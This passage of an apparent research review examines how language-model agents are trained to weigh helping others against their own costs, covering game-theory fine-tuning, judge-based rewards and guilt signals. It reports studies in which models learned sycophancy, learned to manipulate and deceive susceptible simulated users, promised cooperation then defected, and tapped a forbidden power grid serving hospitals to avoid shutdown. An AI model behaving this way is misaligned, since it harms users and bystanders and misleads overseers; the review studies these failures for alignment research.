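Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four other matrix games, with the moves renamed action3 and action4. The norm carried over well, and models trained on it almost never defected against a cooperator. Models trained on the sum cooperated nearly all the time, even in a game where the highest total required defection. They had learned to cooperate rather than to maximize the total. Cooperating was the best move in every round of their training game, so they couldn't have learned the difference from it. Similarly, a reward model can't learn to weigh costs from comparisons at a single cost.

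Swapping the meanings of action1 and action2 at test time also changed the models' behaviour, because training had tied each meaning to its label. The test with new labels is weaker than it looks, since the lower number still stood for cooperation.

### Computing the right answer first

Another approach works out the best move from a formula and trains the model to reproduce the working. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, did this for two characters from economic theory. *Homo economicus* is purely self-interested:

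*U* = expected own points, given its beliefs about the other player

*Homo moralis* also asks, in the spirit of Kant, what would happen if everyone acted as it does:

*U* = (1 − κ) × expected own points, given its beliefs + κ × expected own points if the other player followed the same strategy

The other player's points appear in neither formula. But when both players face the same choice, κ does the job of *w*. Helping changes the first part of the second formula by −*c* and the second part by *b* − *c*, so the total changes by

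(1 − κ)(−*c*) + κ(*b* − *c*) = κ*b* − *c*.

In the running example with 3 and 8 points, κ = 0.5 gives +1, the same as the prosocial sum. The two match only if the players can swap roles. An agent that will never need help gains nothing from imagining that the other player would do the same for it.

Lu and colleagues used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before replying. The agent is equally likely to have either role. In one example, each player earns 81 points if both cooperate and 38 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 90 and the cooperator earns 34. The beliefs about opponents come from experiments with people, in which 33% cooperated when moving first, 28% cooperated after the first player cooperated, and 11% cooperated after the first player defected.

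For a first mover, cooperating earns 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2 points on average, and defecting earns 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7, so even *homo economicus* cooperates when it moves first. As second mover it always defects, because defecting earns 90 points instead of 81 if the first mover cooperated, and 38 instead of 34 if the first mover defected.

*Homo moralis* differs in its reply to cooperation. The table compares two strategies, both of which cooperate first and answer defection with defection.

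| Reply to cooperation | Own points, given beliefs | Own points if both do the same | *U* at κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | 51.2 | 62 | 56.6 |
| Cooperate | 49.7 | 81 | 65.3 |

(The 62 is the average of 34 and 90, since the agent could be in either role.) So *homo moralis* returns cooperation, giving up 9 points to bring the other player 47.

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to act as either a self-interested or a moral character, using 400 worked examples for each, all with different payoffs. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o returned cooperation 98% of the time, compared with 31% for people, and its choices hardly changed with the payoffs. After fine-tuning, the self-interested version never returned cooperation, while the moral version returned it 89% of the time.

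The moral version had learned more than a habit of cooperating, as one of the six test games shows. Returning cooperation in that game loses the agent 45 points and gains the other player only 35, so it is over-sacrifice at any weight up to 1.29. The untrained model still cooperated 90% of the time. The moral version cooperated only 32% of the time, compared with 100% in the other five games. It could probably make this distinction, which Gemma couldn't, because the payoffs varied during its training.

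Transfer to other games was much less exact. In the trust game, the supposedly self-interested version returned money to the investor 55% of the time. Lu and colleagues say a Kantian player in the ultimatum game should propose an unequal split and accept any offer, but their moral version always proposed an equal split and accepted only 49% of offers. When accepting an offer earned 15 points and rejecting it earned 10, both versions nearly always rejected it.

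The models also set prices for two competing firms. When the prompt stressed competition, the moral version charged less than the standard competitive equilibrium. Lower prices are good for buyers, but under the formula a firm should charge more, because it considers what it would earn if its rival charged the same price. Training seems to have given the model a general idea of acting morally, which it applied in its own way.

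### Why ordinary training ends in greed

In both methods, the trainers chose a moral target. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) instead had two language models play each other, with each learning from its own points. They used GRPO to train several open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on a prisoner's dilemma with moves called A and B and on two bargaining games.

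In the richer bargaining game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide coins that are usually worth 10 points each to one player and 1 point each to the other. Neither knows at first who values them more. Each sends one message, then both submit their demands. If there are ten coins and both players demand them all, the coins are split evenly and the players get 50 points and 5. If the player who values them less concedes everything, they get 100 and 0. Conceding loses that player 5 points and gains the other 50, so the break-even weight is only 0.1. The favourable role switches between players from round to round, so both would also earn more over time by taking turns conceding.

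Every model ended up greedy in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, they all started out more cooperative and became less so during training. In Trust-and-Split, they learned to tell the truth about who valued the coins more and then demand all of them anyway. Ordinary training adjusts each player as if the other's behaviour were fixed, and against a partner that doesn't retaliate, taking more always earns a player more points. The models' cooperative habits from human text gave them a better starting point than small networks have, but training removed those habits.

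Rewarding both players with the sum of their points produced full cooperation between them, though greedy opponents could easily exploit the result. Piche and colleagues therefore used Advantage Alignment, which changes how strongly training reinforces each move. Ordinary training uses only the agent's own advantage from the move, *A*. With *A*′ for the other player's advantage, Advantage Alignment uses

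*A* + *v* × *A*′

where *v* is proportional to the sum of the agent's own earlier advantages, with recent rounds counting for more. In effect, *v* is a trade-off weight that depends on how the game has gone so far. Take a move with *A* = −3 and *A*′ = 8. If earlier rounds went well and *v* = 0.5, the total is +1 and training makes the move more likely. If they went badly and *v* = −0.5, the total is −7 and training makes it less likely.

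The result was conditional cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models learned tit-for-tat. In the bargaining game without messages, they obtained about 86% of what full cooperation would bring, although a single defection could end cooperation for good. In Trust-and-Split, six of eight training runs reached the cooperative outcome. New agents trained against those six learned to cooperate as well, because they couldn't earn more by being greedy. (The two less successful runs weren't part of this test.)

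This is less useful than it sounds for teaching an agent to help at a real cost, because even an agent with *w* = 0 gains by conceding coins in one round so that the other player concedes them in the next. Such an agent has no obvious reason to help a stranger who can never return the favour. Piche and colleagues report no test outside the games they trained on, so their results don't show whether it would.

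### Cooperating with peers nobody trained

A developer usually controls only one of the agents in a shared system. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained one agent to cooperate and to persuade the others to do the same. In their Red-Black Game, two teams of five discuss and vote on a joint move in each of ten rounds. Each team gains 3 points if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Compared with defecting, a team that cooperates gives up 3 points and raises the other team's score by 9, so the break-even weight is again 1/3. Three of the rounds multiply all the points by 3, 5 or 10, which increases the gain from defecting but doesn't change the break-even weight.

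The training data came from 10,000 games played by a larger model, Kimi-K2. Hsing and colleagues kept examples in which it cooperated and argued from the collective good, whatever the opponent had done, and discarded any in which it reasoned from retaliation. This selection is nearly the opposite of Advantage Alignment. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, on the examples they kept.

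In scenarios that the training data didn't include, a team of five untrained Qwen models cooperated in 24.8% of rounds. Replacing one of them with the trained model raised this to 62.2%, and a team of five trained models reached 95.6%. Much of the increase came from persuasion, since the rate was only 38% when the trained agent could state its vote but not argue for it. A team of five models trained on general reasoning examples instead cooperated only 31% of the time. A model trained to argue for defection influenced its teammates just as strongly. The teammates persuaded to cooperate also vote to give up points, so in a real system one developer's agent would be persuading other agents to give up their principals' resources.

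Hsing and colleagues tested whether the training transferred to Sugarscape, a simulated world where 100 agents gather two foods and have to trade to survive. All the agents had instructions to exploit others. Populations of trained agents completed 91.5% of their trades, compared with 21.6% for untrained ones, even though the model had been trained only on the Red-Black Game. But the trained agents also ended up three times as wealthy and lived longer. Since they benefited from trading honestly, the result shows that they coordinated better, but not that they would accept a net loss to help others.

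Every agent in that test's population had the same training, so their partners were not unknown peers either. When only half the population was trained, trades between untrained agents succeeded 38.2% of the time, compared with 34.8% when no agents were trained, and the gap was much wider late in the simulation. In a public goods game, four trained agents also raised their untrained partners' contributions by about a quarter.

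### Reasoning models that keep their points

Training for other skills may push models the other way. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models trained to reason at length with ordinary models from the same developers. In its public goods game, each of four players can put money into a pot, which doubles and is then shared equally. Each unit contributed returns half a unit to the giver and gives the other three players 1.5 units in total, so the break-even weight is again 1/3.

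| Cooperation rate | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 96% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking (reasoning) | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0% | 0% |

In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions. But after ten rounds, groups of four o1 models averaged 740 points, while groups of four GPT-4o models averaged 3,932.

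The models in each pair differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o reason in steps. With 15 steps, its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33%. However, GPT-4o wrote the steps, and one published example ends with an instruction to ensure its self-interest. Part of the drop may therefore come from such an instruction.

Newer evidence doesn't support a general rule that reasoning makes models selfish. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested 41 open models on six games. On average, reasoning versions came about as close to the best group outcome as the others, and asking a model to reason step by step made no difference.

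The developer may matter more. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across successive generations of OpenAI's models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's.

A model may cooperate often only to avoid retaliation. The newest Google models in Affonso's study always defected once punishment became impossible. Anthropic's frontier models still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round of a repeated game, when cooperating no longer benefits a selfish player. That is better evidence that a model puts a positive weight on the other player's payoff, though a habit of cooperating would produce the same result.

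### When the points leave people out

In these games, everyone affected has a score, but in MoralSim, a test from *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025), some of the people affected have none. MoralSim places the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game in three business settings: reporting income honestly to a partner, protecting users' privacy, and making a product without harming the environment.

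In the privacy version, two firms choose whether to train a model on data that violates users' privacy. If 100 users arrive in a month and both firms behave well, each gets 50. If one cheats, it gets 75 and the other gets 25. When its rival behaves well, a firm that also behaves well therefore gets 25 fewer users than it would by cheating, and the rival gets 25 more, so the break-even weight is 1. Few agents would give up that many users for a competitor's sake. The main reason to behave well is to protect users' privacy, but the game awards no points for that.

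Across nine models, the share of moral choices ranged from 7.9% for Qwen-3-235B-A22B to 76.3% for GPT-4o-mini. Every model cooperated more often in these settings than in a neutral version of the same games (GPT-4o, for example, rose from 20% to 68%), so the models responded to considerations other than points. All nine made fewer moral choices when a low payoff could end the simulation for them. GPT-4o-mini stayed above the survival threshold in only 52% of the rounds where it was at risk, while Qwen always did.

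Most models behaved best towards the business partner and worst when the harm fell on users. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the relationship between the players explains this, since the two firms in the privacy setting were competitors. The models could also be giving less weight to people who aren't players. A reward computed from the players' points can't correct that, because it doesn't count harm to those people.

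### From matrix games to real budgets

The hope is that a model that learns to give up points to help others in a game will also give up computing time or money when somebody needs it more. The closest evidence comes from Kumar and colleagues, who had the same 41 models work in teams to analyse data and write scientific reports under a shared budget. Models that cooperated more in the games produced more accurate and complete reports, even after controlling for general ability.

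This is a correlation across untrained models, so it can't show that changing a model's play would change its work. The games that predicted the reports also didn't clearly test sacrifice. In one of them, each player's payoff is twice the lowest effort anyone makes, minus the player's own effort, so a selfish player who expects everyone else to choose an effort of 10 will also choose 10. In a game that did require sacrifice, leaving one unit in a common pool lost a player 0.7 points and gained the others 2.7, and models came close to the best group outcome only 0.5% of the time. The report-writing teams also shared a single goal, so no agent had to neglect its own task for another's.

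Other results suggest that play in matrix games is fragile. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), the larger models cooperated nearly 100% of the time when the moves were called Cooperate and Defect. When the moves were called Circle and Square, all four models tested switched to noisy, mixed play. Cooperation in these games may therefore not carry over to a real request for computing time, which has neither pair of labels.

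Larger stakes may also change behaviour. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that multiplying all the payoffs by the same factor changed how often models cooperated, and that the size of the change varied with the model and the language. If *w* were fixed, cooperation would not change, because *c* and *b* grow together. Lu and colleagues found no such effect in untrained GPT-4o when they raised the value of a point from $0.50 to $5,000, but those dollars were hypothetical.

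None of the four training studies reports how its models behave when helping uses up a budget that their own task needs. The studies measured transfer to other games, simulated markets and hypothetical dilemmas. There is good reason to doubt that the transfer would extend further, because most of the untrained models that Cassel and colleagues tested gave far more in one setting than in another with the same break-even weight.

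The missing experiment would not be hard to run. A researcher could train a model on games with varied payoffs, as Lu and colleagues did, and compare its switch points on a task like the shared computing cluster before and after training. The beneficiary should be unable to repay the favour, so that conditional cooperation isn't mistaken for a positive weight.

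## Rewards from human raters, users and model judges

Outside games, most help has no preset point value. When a colleague asks an agent for some of its machine time, nobody has specified how the delay will affect the agent's own task or how much the colleague will gain. The developer can instead have a hired rater, the user or another language model judge how helpful or caring the agent was, and use that judgement as the reward.

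### From a judgement to a change in the model

Suppose, as in the running example, that the agent loses 3 points by giving up the machine time, the colleague gains 8, and the right weight is *w* = 0.5. The training program samples three replies to the colleague's request, and a judge scores each out of 10. The scores below are invented.

| Reply | *w* × *b* − *c* | Judge's score | Score minus average |
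|---|---|---|---|
| A sympathetic apology, but no machine time | 0 | 8 | +1 |
| A curt note that the machine will be free at 2 a.m. | +1 | 4 | −3 |
| Warm praise for the colleague's plan, and machine time at once for a job that the agent can tell will crash | −3 | 9 | +2 |

The algorithm then changes the model's parameters to make each reply more or less likely, in proportion to the number in the last column. That one number covers the whole reply, so the algorithm can't separate the effect of the kind words from that of the machine time. After many rounds, the agent apologises more, wastes more machine time, and stops giving the one kind of help that was worth its cost.

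The judge in this example can score wrongly without being careless, because a judge usually sees only the conversation and whatever result is visible during scoring. What the agent gave up to help is recorded in its task records, and the benefit arrives overnight. The judge therefore rewards warm language as if it were help, and rewards pleasing the user as if that served the user's interests. It also gives less reward to help that required a sacrifice but disappoints at first, even if the colleague is grateful by morning.

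In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues list "politeness inflation" and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) among the surface features that models learn to exaggerate when an evaluator reduces many qualities to one score. If the agent also earns reward for its own task, few responses will score higher than a sympathetic refusal, which pleases the judge and leaves the agent its machine time for that task.

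The three kinds of judge miss different things. A user can best judge whether the help worked, but usually rates it too early and rarely knows what the agent's principal gave up. A hired rater reads a stranger's conversation and may never learn how things turned out. A model judge is cheap enough to score millions of replies, but according to Wang and colleagues, the reward reflects that model's blind spots and preferences in language.

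### A simulated user's mood as the reward

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to make simulated users feel better. The language model DeepSeek-V3 played each user, who had a personality, a backstory and a hidden goal for the conversation. After each reply, DeepSeek-V3 worked out how it had made the user feel and updated an emotion score between 0 and 100. The reward for the whole conversation was the final score divided by 100.

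They used this reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 500 scenarios. Its average score on a test with the same kind of simulated user rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time. The share of conversations that ended with the user's mood below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. The model's results in mathematics and coding hardly changed. Because no formula defines comfort, the improvement with simulated users is good evidence that a judged reward can teach something a computed reward can't.

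The model may partly have learned what raises DeepSeek-V3's scores, because DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both training and testing. Wang and colleagues point out that the scores correlate with an established psychological questionnaire about relationships. That is reassuring about the simulated feelings, but it doesn't show that the users ended up better off.

The hidden goals show how an agent can please users without serving them. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the user believes they did nothing wrong and wants the other person to agree. Agreement raises the user's mood whether or not they were at fault. In another 57, the user wants praise. But exactly half of all the scenarios call for reflection, analysis or advice, and flattery alone shouldn't satisfy those users.

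Even so, praise and expressions of deep empathy became much more common during training, while advice stayed rare in every run. A piece of advice lowered the simulated user's mood by about 4 points on average at the start of training, but raised it slightly by the end of the best run. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had learned when and how to advise. That is plausible, but the only evidence that the advice was good is that the simulated user's mood improved.

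RLVER also can't reward a model for benefits that come after the conversation ends. A conversation lasts at most ten turns and stops early if the user's mood falls to zero, so advice that upsets someone today but saves their job next month loses reward and never regains it. The model also gave up nothing by helping, because comforting the user was its whole task. RLVER therefore trains the model to express care but gives it no *c* to weigh.

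Training with a stricter judge can produce a worse model. Wang and colleagues tried a more demanding simulated user, which hid its goal and didn't warm to general encouragement. It responded well to 33% of supportive moves, compared with 52% for the standard user. The model trained on it scored 66.4 instead of 79.2 on the standard test, and 44.7 instead of 59.6 on a test with demanding users. Its practical suggestions also got worse during training. The researchers think a weak model rarely pleases a strict judge and so gets little feedback to learn from. Developers who want to use a stricter judge may therefore have to start training with a lenient one.

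### Warmth brings agreement with it

A reward for mood pushes a model toward warmth, which may bring other changes. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, studied those changes without a reward. They had GPT-4o make 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations warmer while keeping their content. Then they trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies and tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

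| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of deference to the model | 5.2 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In the researchers' illustration, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the user, while the warm model sympathizes and agrees. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across tasks, so an extra 7 percentage points is a large increase.

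Several checks suggest that warmth itself was responsible. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, their error rates stayed about the same or fell. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, but their error rates were still 7.0 points higher after adjusting for length. A developer who relied on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics would have missed the problem, because scores held up except for the smallest model on one test.

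The training data may be flawed. GPT-4o was told to preserve the content, but the researchers compared only 50 rewritten replies with the originals. If the rewriting sometimes softened a correction, the models learned some of their agreeableness directly from the examples. The cold versions don't rule this out, because making a reply colder is unlikely to soften its corrections. The models are also from 2024, and people may seldom combine sadness, a false belief and a factual question in one message. The journal title, with its "can reduce", is suitably more cautious than the preprint's, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025).

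Developers who use judges risk rewarding agreement along with warmth when raters prefer warm answers to cold ones. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that raters may already have taught models to favour harmony over honesty, though their experiment had no raters and so couldn't test this. In the flat-Earth example, the honest model loses no task points by correcting the user. If the user were the judge, the model would lose reward for the correction, and training would make such corrections rarer.

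### Users who reward what harms them

OpenAI ran into this problem on a large scale in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users in small trials had liked the new version. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

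According to this account, OpenAI added a new reward to a total that combined several, and this gave approval more weight relative to the other rewards than the company intended. However, OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users and found that the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

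A model can earn a higher average rating by manipulating only the users who are susceptible to it. Suppose an ordinary reply earns a rating of 6 from everyone, while a manipulative reply earns 9 from the susceptible 2% and 2 from the rest. A model that manipulates everyone averages 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 2 = 2.14, so training discourages that. A model that manipulates only the susceptible users averages 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 6 = 6.06. The increase of 0.06 would be hard to notice in the company's statistics. But training responds to the reward in each conversation, and manipulation raises that reward by 3 points when the user is susceptible.

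To reduce manipulation, Williams and colleagues tried additional safety training and a second judge that screened out manipulative replies before the model learned from them. Each helped in some settings and backfired in others, where the models sometimes learned subtler manipulation. The users were simulated, so the 2% isn't an estimate for real people. The warmth experiments give some reason to expect a similar pattern outside the simulation. The warm models hadn't learned to exploit anyone, but they made the most extra errors when users said they were sad, and these were the people who most needed a reliable answer.

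### Apologies with and without compensation

If judges reward kind words, it matters how well those words predict what an agent will do. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested this in a prisoner's dilemma where points are penalties. They told a model that it had just betrayed a cooperative partner, leaving itself with a penalty of 0 and the partner with up to 10. The model could then apologise and, in one version, also take over some of the partner's penalty points. Both players then chose whether to cooperate in the next round.

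The partner was another copy of the same model, and each model had 30 trials after a betrayal.

| Model | Apologised | Also compensated | Average compensation | Cooperated next, among those that compensated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30 | 14 | 3.7 points | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30 | 29 | 4.4 points | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 | 8 | 5.0 points | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 30 | 3.5 points | 60% |

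A judge who checked only for an apology would have given all four models full marks. But the models differed in how often they compensated their partner (second column). Gemini did so in about a quarter of the trials and Mistral in all of them.

Apologies also did not reliably predict later behaviour. When the partner had betrayed Mistral, Mistral apologised in all 30 trials of the version without compensation or a record of earlier rounds, and every trial ended with both players defecting. In a related trial, Mistral proposed cooperating in the next round and then defected.

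An apology with compensation is better evidence than one without, because the speaker gives something up, but it didn't guarantee cooperation either. Claude and its partner both cooperated after 3 of the 14 apologies with compensation, compared with 9 of the 16 without. These numbers are small, and the models chose when to compensate, so the difference may reflect the situations in which they did so. The loss was also only nominal, because the game ended after the next move and the transferred points affected no later score.

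Ufeoshi and colleagues let the models transfer points one for one, as in the dictator game, so under the simple rule an agent at *w* = 0.5 shouldn't compensate its partner. Most people would still say that someone who gained by betraying a partner owes them something, which is a reason to give more weight to harm the agent caused. A judge with information about who caused the harm can take this into account. The judge should score the apology, the transfer and the next move separately, because an agent given a single score for how sorry it seems can earn the whole reward with the apology.

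### Does human feedback make models too generous?

Sycophancy and empty apologies sound helpful but provide too little help. Raters could also teach models to give away more than anyone would want them to, because raters give up nothing by approving of a generous offer.

Araujo and Uhlig (2026) suggest in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* that this has happened. They had six models propose how to split sums from $10 to $10,000 in the ultimatum game, where both players get nothing if the second player refuses the offer. People typically offer a little over 40%. The models' average offers were as follows.

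| Model | Average share offered |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% |

Araujo and Uhlig think that reinforcement learning from human feedback may have over-corrected for politeness in models that offer more than half. This is a reasonable guess, but their experiment can't confirm it because they didn't compare any model before and after such training. Developers tune all chat models of this kind to be helpful, often with human feedback, yet the offers range from 7.5% to 68%. If human feedback caused the high offers, something else must explain why its effects differed so much between models.

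The models' explanations suggest another cause. Most models treated rejection as the main danger and offered more to avoid it. In one case, Mistral advised a person to keep $1 out of $10 and give $9 to an AI, on the grounds that this made a payment more likely. A model that reasons this way is playing badly and may have no concern for the other player. Stated reasons are weak evidence, as Araujo and Uhlig warn. A better test is the dictator game, in which the other player can't refuse. Zhang and colleagues' small Llama model gave away 46% in that game, so trying to avoid rejection can't explain all such giving.

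The larger Llama model's generosity also depended heavily on whose money it was. It offered an estimated 92% of $10 when it played for itself against another AI, but about 20% when it advised a person. Feedback that rewards an assistant for serving its user could produce this pattern, because the model would guard the user's money and give away its own. In that case, the feedback would have taught the model to respect its principal, which developers should want. The other models didn't show such a sharp contrast, and all the money was hypothetical.

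To settle the question, a researcher would need to run the same dictator game on one model at several stages of training. If the offers jump when preference training begins, the raters are probably responsible. Murthy and colleagues' measurements of honesty and kindness during training suggest that the starting model could matter more.

### Why developers still need judges

Developers usually can't avoid these errors by computing every reward from outcomes, because some outcomes, such as whether a grieving user feels comforted, can't be scored directly. In RLVER's scenarios, one user wants criticism and another wants only to be heard, so a reply that helps the first would hurt the second. Unlike a formula that counts words of comfort, a judge who reads the conversation can tell what each user wants.

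A judge can also notice people the formula leaves out, such as the users in MoralSim's privacy game, who had no points. Judges can consider whether the beneficiary wanted the help, who caused the trouble, and whether the agent broke a promise, without a developer having to foresee each factor and assign it a number.

When outcomes can be counted, a program scores them better than a rater or model judge. In one of Ufeoshi and colleagues' trials, Claude proposed that both players "cooperate" by choosing the option that was actually defection. The friendly message could easily fool a rater, but not a program that checks the move. So it makes sense to have a program compute the costs and benefits that leave a record, and to use judges for the rest.

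### Letting the judge see more

Changing the training examples is one improvement researchers have tested. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that training for warmth also makes models easier to talk into harmful answers. Ibrahim and colleagues found no such effect on a standard set of harmful requests, perhaps because the two teams tested with different attacks. Cheung and Yang rewrote the users' side of the training conversations to be disagreeable and paired it with warm, calming replies, which reduced the weakness in experiments on four models. A likely reason is that the model sees examples of staying friendly without giving in. Ibrahim and colleagues propose something similar for accuracy, such as examples of warm but honest disagreement from skilled therapists, but they haven't tested it.

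Delayed ratings can give credit to help that disappoints at first. In 2025, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues tested a simulated delay, called hindsight simulation. Evaluators rated a model's advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses after seeing a plausible account of what happened when a user followed it. Models trained on these ratings served users better than models trained on immediate ones. In the machine-time example, a judge who saw the colleague's finished job the next morning would probably raise the curt note's rating above 4. Simulation avoids the wait, but how well it works depends on how accurately the simulator predicts what will happen.

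None of these training experiments gave the judge a record of what the agent had given up. Such a record would list the cost to the agent's task, who bore it, and what the other party gained. A program could then compute *w* × *b* − *c* from the record, and the judge could add a small bonus for tone. In the example, the curt note is worth +1 and the sympathetic refusal 0, so a tone bonus of up to 0.9 keeps the note ahead, but a bonus of up to 2 would put the refusal ahead again. When *w* × *b* barely exceeds *c*, even a small bonus can reverse the order, but little is lost in those cases.

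Showing the judge only the cost could make matters worse. Ufeoshi and colleagues cite Ohtsubo and Watanabe's finding that people consider an apology more sincere when it costs the speaker more. Judges with the same tendency would reward sacrifice even when it helped no one. They might give the highest score to an agent that gave up its machine time for a colleague's job that was bound to crash, unless the ledger also recorded that the colleague gained nothing.

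A developer can check for this before any training by giving the judge the same reply several times and changing only the ledger. If the cost rises while the benefit stays the same, the score should fall. If the benefit drops to zero, the score should fall below that of a polite refusal.

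## Internal signals that imitate guilt, empathy and approval

A judge can score only what it is shown, and it usually stops scoring when training ends. Some researchers have instead given the agent an internal signal that changes with what the agent does or how others are faring. People seem to work partly this way. Someone who has let a friend down can feel guilty even when nobody is watching, and the guilt may lead her to put things right.

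The table lists four designs. The last column gives a way for the agent to get the pleasant signal, or end the unpleasant one, without helping.

| Design | Input | Output | Loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt and satisfaction | The agent's recent actions and its location | Sentences about its feelings, added to the prompt | Standing in the right place |
| Coupled bodily states | The partner's hunger | Part of the agent's own reward | Not noticing the partner's hunger |
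| Internalised social reward | The situation and the agent's action | A prediction of what an absent caregiver would have given | Actions that the predictor scores too highly |
| Sympathy and approval | What the agent believes others feel | Reward | Changing the belief instead of helping |

Researchers have used only the second and third of these to train agents. The first works through the prompt alone, and the fourth is a theory about people that might guide the design of an AI.

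### Guilt and satisfaction in a survival game

*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) introduces DECIDE-SIM, a game for four copies of the same language model. Each agent uses one unit of power per turn for 13 turns and shuts down permanently if it runs out. It can draw power from a shared battery or from a forbidden city grid, which yields 10 units at a time. The prompt includes a warning that the grid supplies hospitals and homes, so tapping it harms people. Agents can also give each other power, but only when both are at a discussion table, and moving there takes a turn.

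In the scarcest version, each of the four agents starts with 10 units and needs 12.5, and the battery holds 10. If each agent draws 2.5 units, all of them survive without the grid. In the other two versions, agents start with 15 or 30 units and need no more.

Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen 2.5 72B, two models that newer ones have since replaced, were among the worst offenders of the eleven tested. Mohammadi and Yavari gave these two models a guilt variable *G* and a satisfaction variable *S*, which they label cortisol and endorphin. Both have a maximum of 10 and change every turn as follows:

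*G* ← max(0, *G* − 1) + 10 if the agent tapped the grid

*S* ← max(0, *S* − 1) + 8 if the agent gave or received power + 5 if it is at the discussion table

When a variable passes a threshold, the program adds a sentence to the agent's prompt without changing the model's parameters. The sentence for guilt describes a strong feeling of guilt and an impulse to correct the mistake.

The table shows totals for all four agents under scarcity, averaged over ten runs.

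| | Gemini: grid taps | Gemini: gifts of power | Gemini: messages | Qwen: grid taps | Qwen: gifts of power | Qwen: messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added signal | 36.0 | 0 | 0.2 | 31.3 | 0 | 3.4 |
| Guilt and satisfaction | 8.2 | 2.3 | 10.9 | 6.9 | 0.6 | 16.2 |
| Guilt only | 8.8 | 1.4 | 9.8 | 8.9 | 0.4 | 12.6 |
| Satisfaction only | 33.1 | 0 | 1.9 | 20.3 | 0 | 10.1 |
| Both, with a memory of past guilt | 5.7 | 5.6 | 15.4 | 3.9 | 0.9 | 18.0 |
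| Feelings described in advance | 8.5 | 5.5 | 11.8 | 20.8 | 1.9 | 6.1 |

Mohammadi and Yavari report that the system cut transgressions by up to 54%. This is a difference in percentage points, since Gemini went from tapping the grid in 69% of its turns to about 15%. The number of taps fell by 77%, so 54% understates the effect.

Their other headline figure, a rise of over 1,000% in cooperation, is misleading. It refers to Gemini's score, which rose from 0.2 to 10.94. The 10.94 adds 10.9 messages per run to 0.04 gifts per turn, so almost all of it comes from messages. Gifts of power rose from none to 2.3 per run for Gemini, and from none to 0.6 for Qwen.

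Most of those gifts probably helped nobody. With both signals active, the four Gemini agents started with 40 units between them and took about 82 from the grid and 10 from the battery, but they needed only about 50. An agent with power to spare was usually giving it to another agent with power to spare, so *c* and *b* were both close to zero. The hospitals and homes that lost electricity got nothing back. In one log, an agent that had tapped the grid planned to make up for this harm by giving power to the other agents.

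### Guilt that comes too late

Guilt accounted for most of the effect. Satisfaction alone produced no gifts under scarcity and barely reduced Gemini's use of the grid. This is likely because an agent reads about its satisfaction only after it has given or received power or visited the table, so an agent that never does any of these things gets no information that they increase satisfaction.

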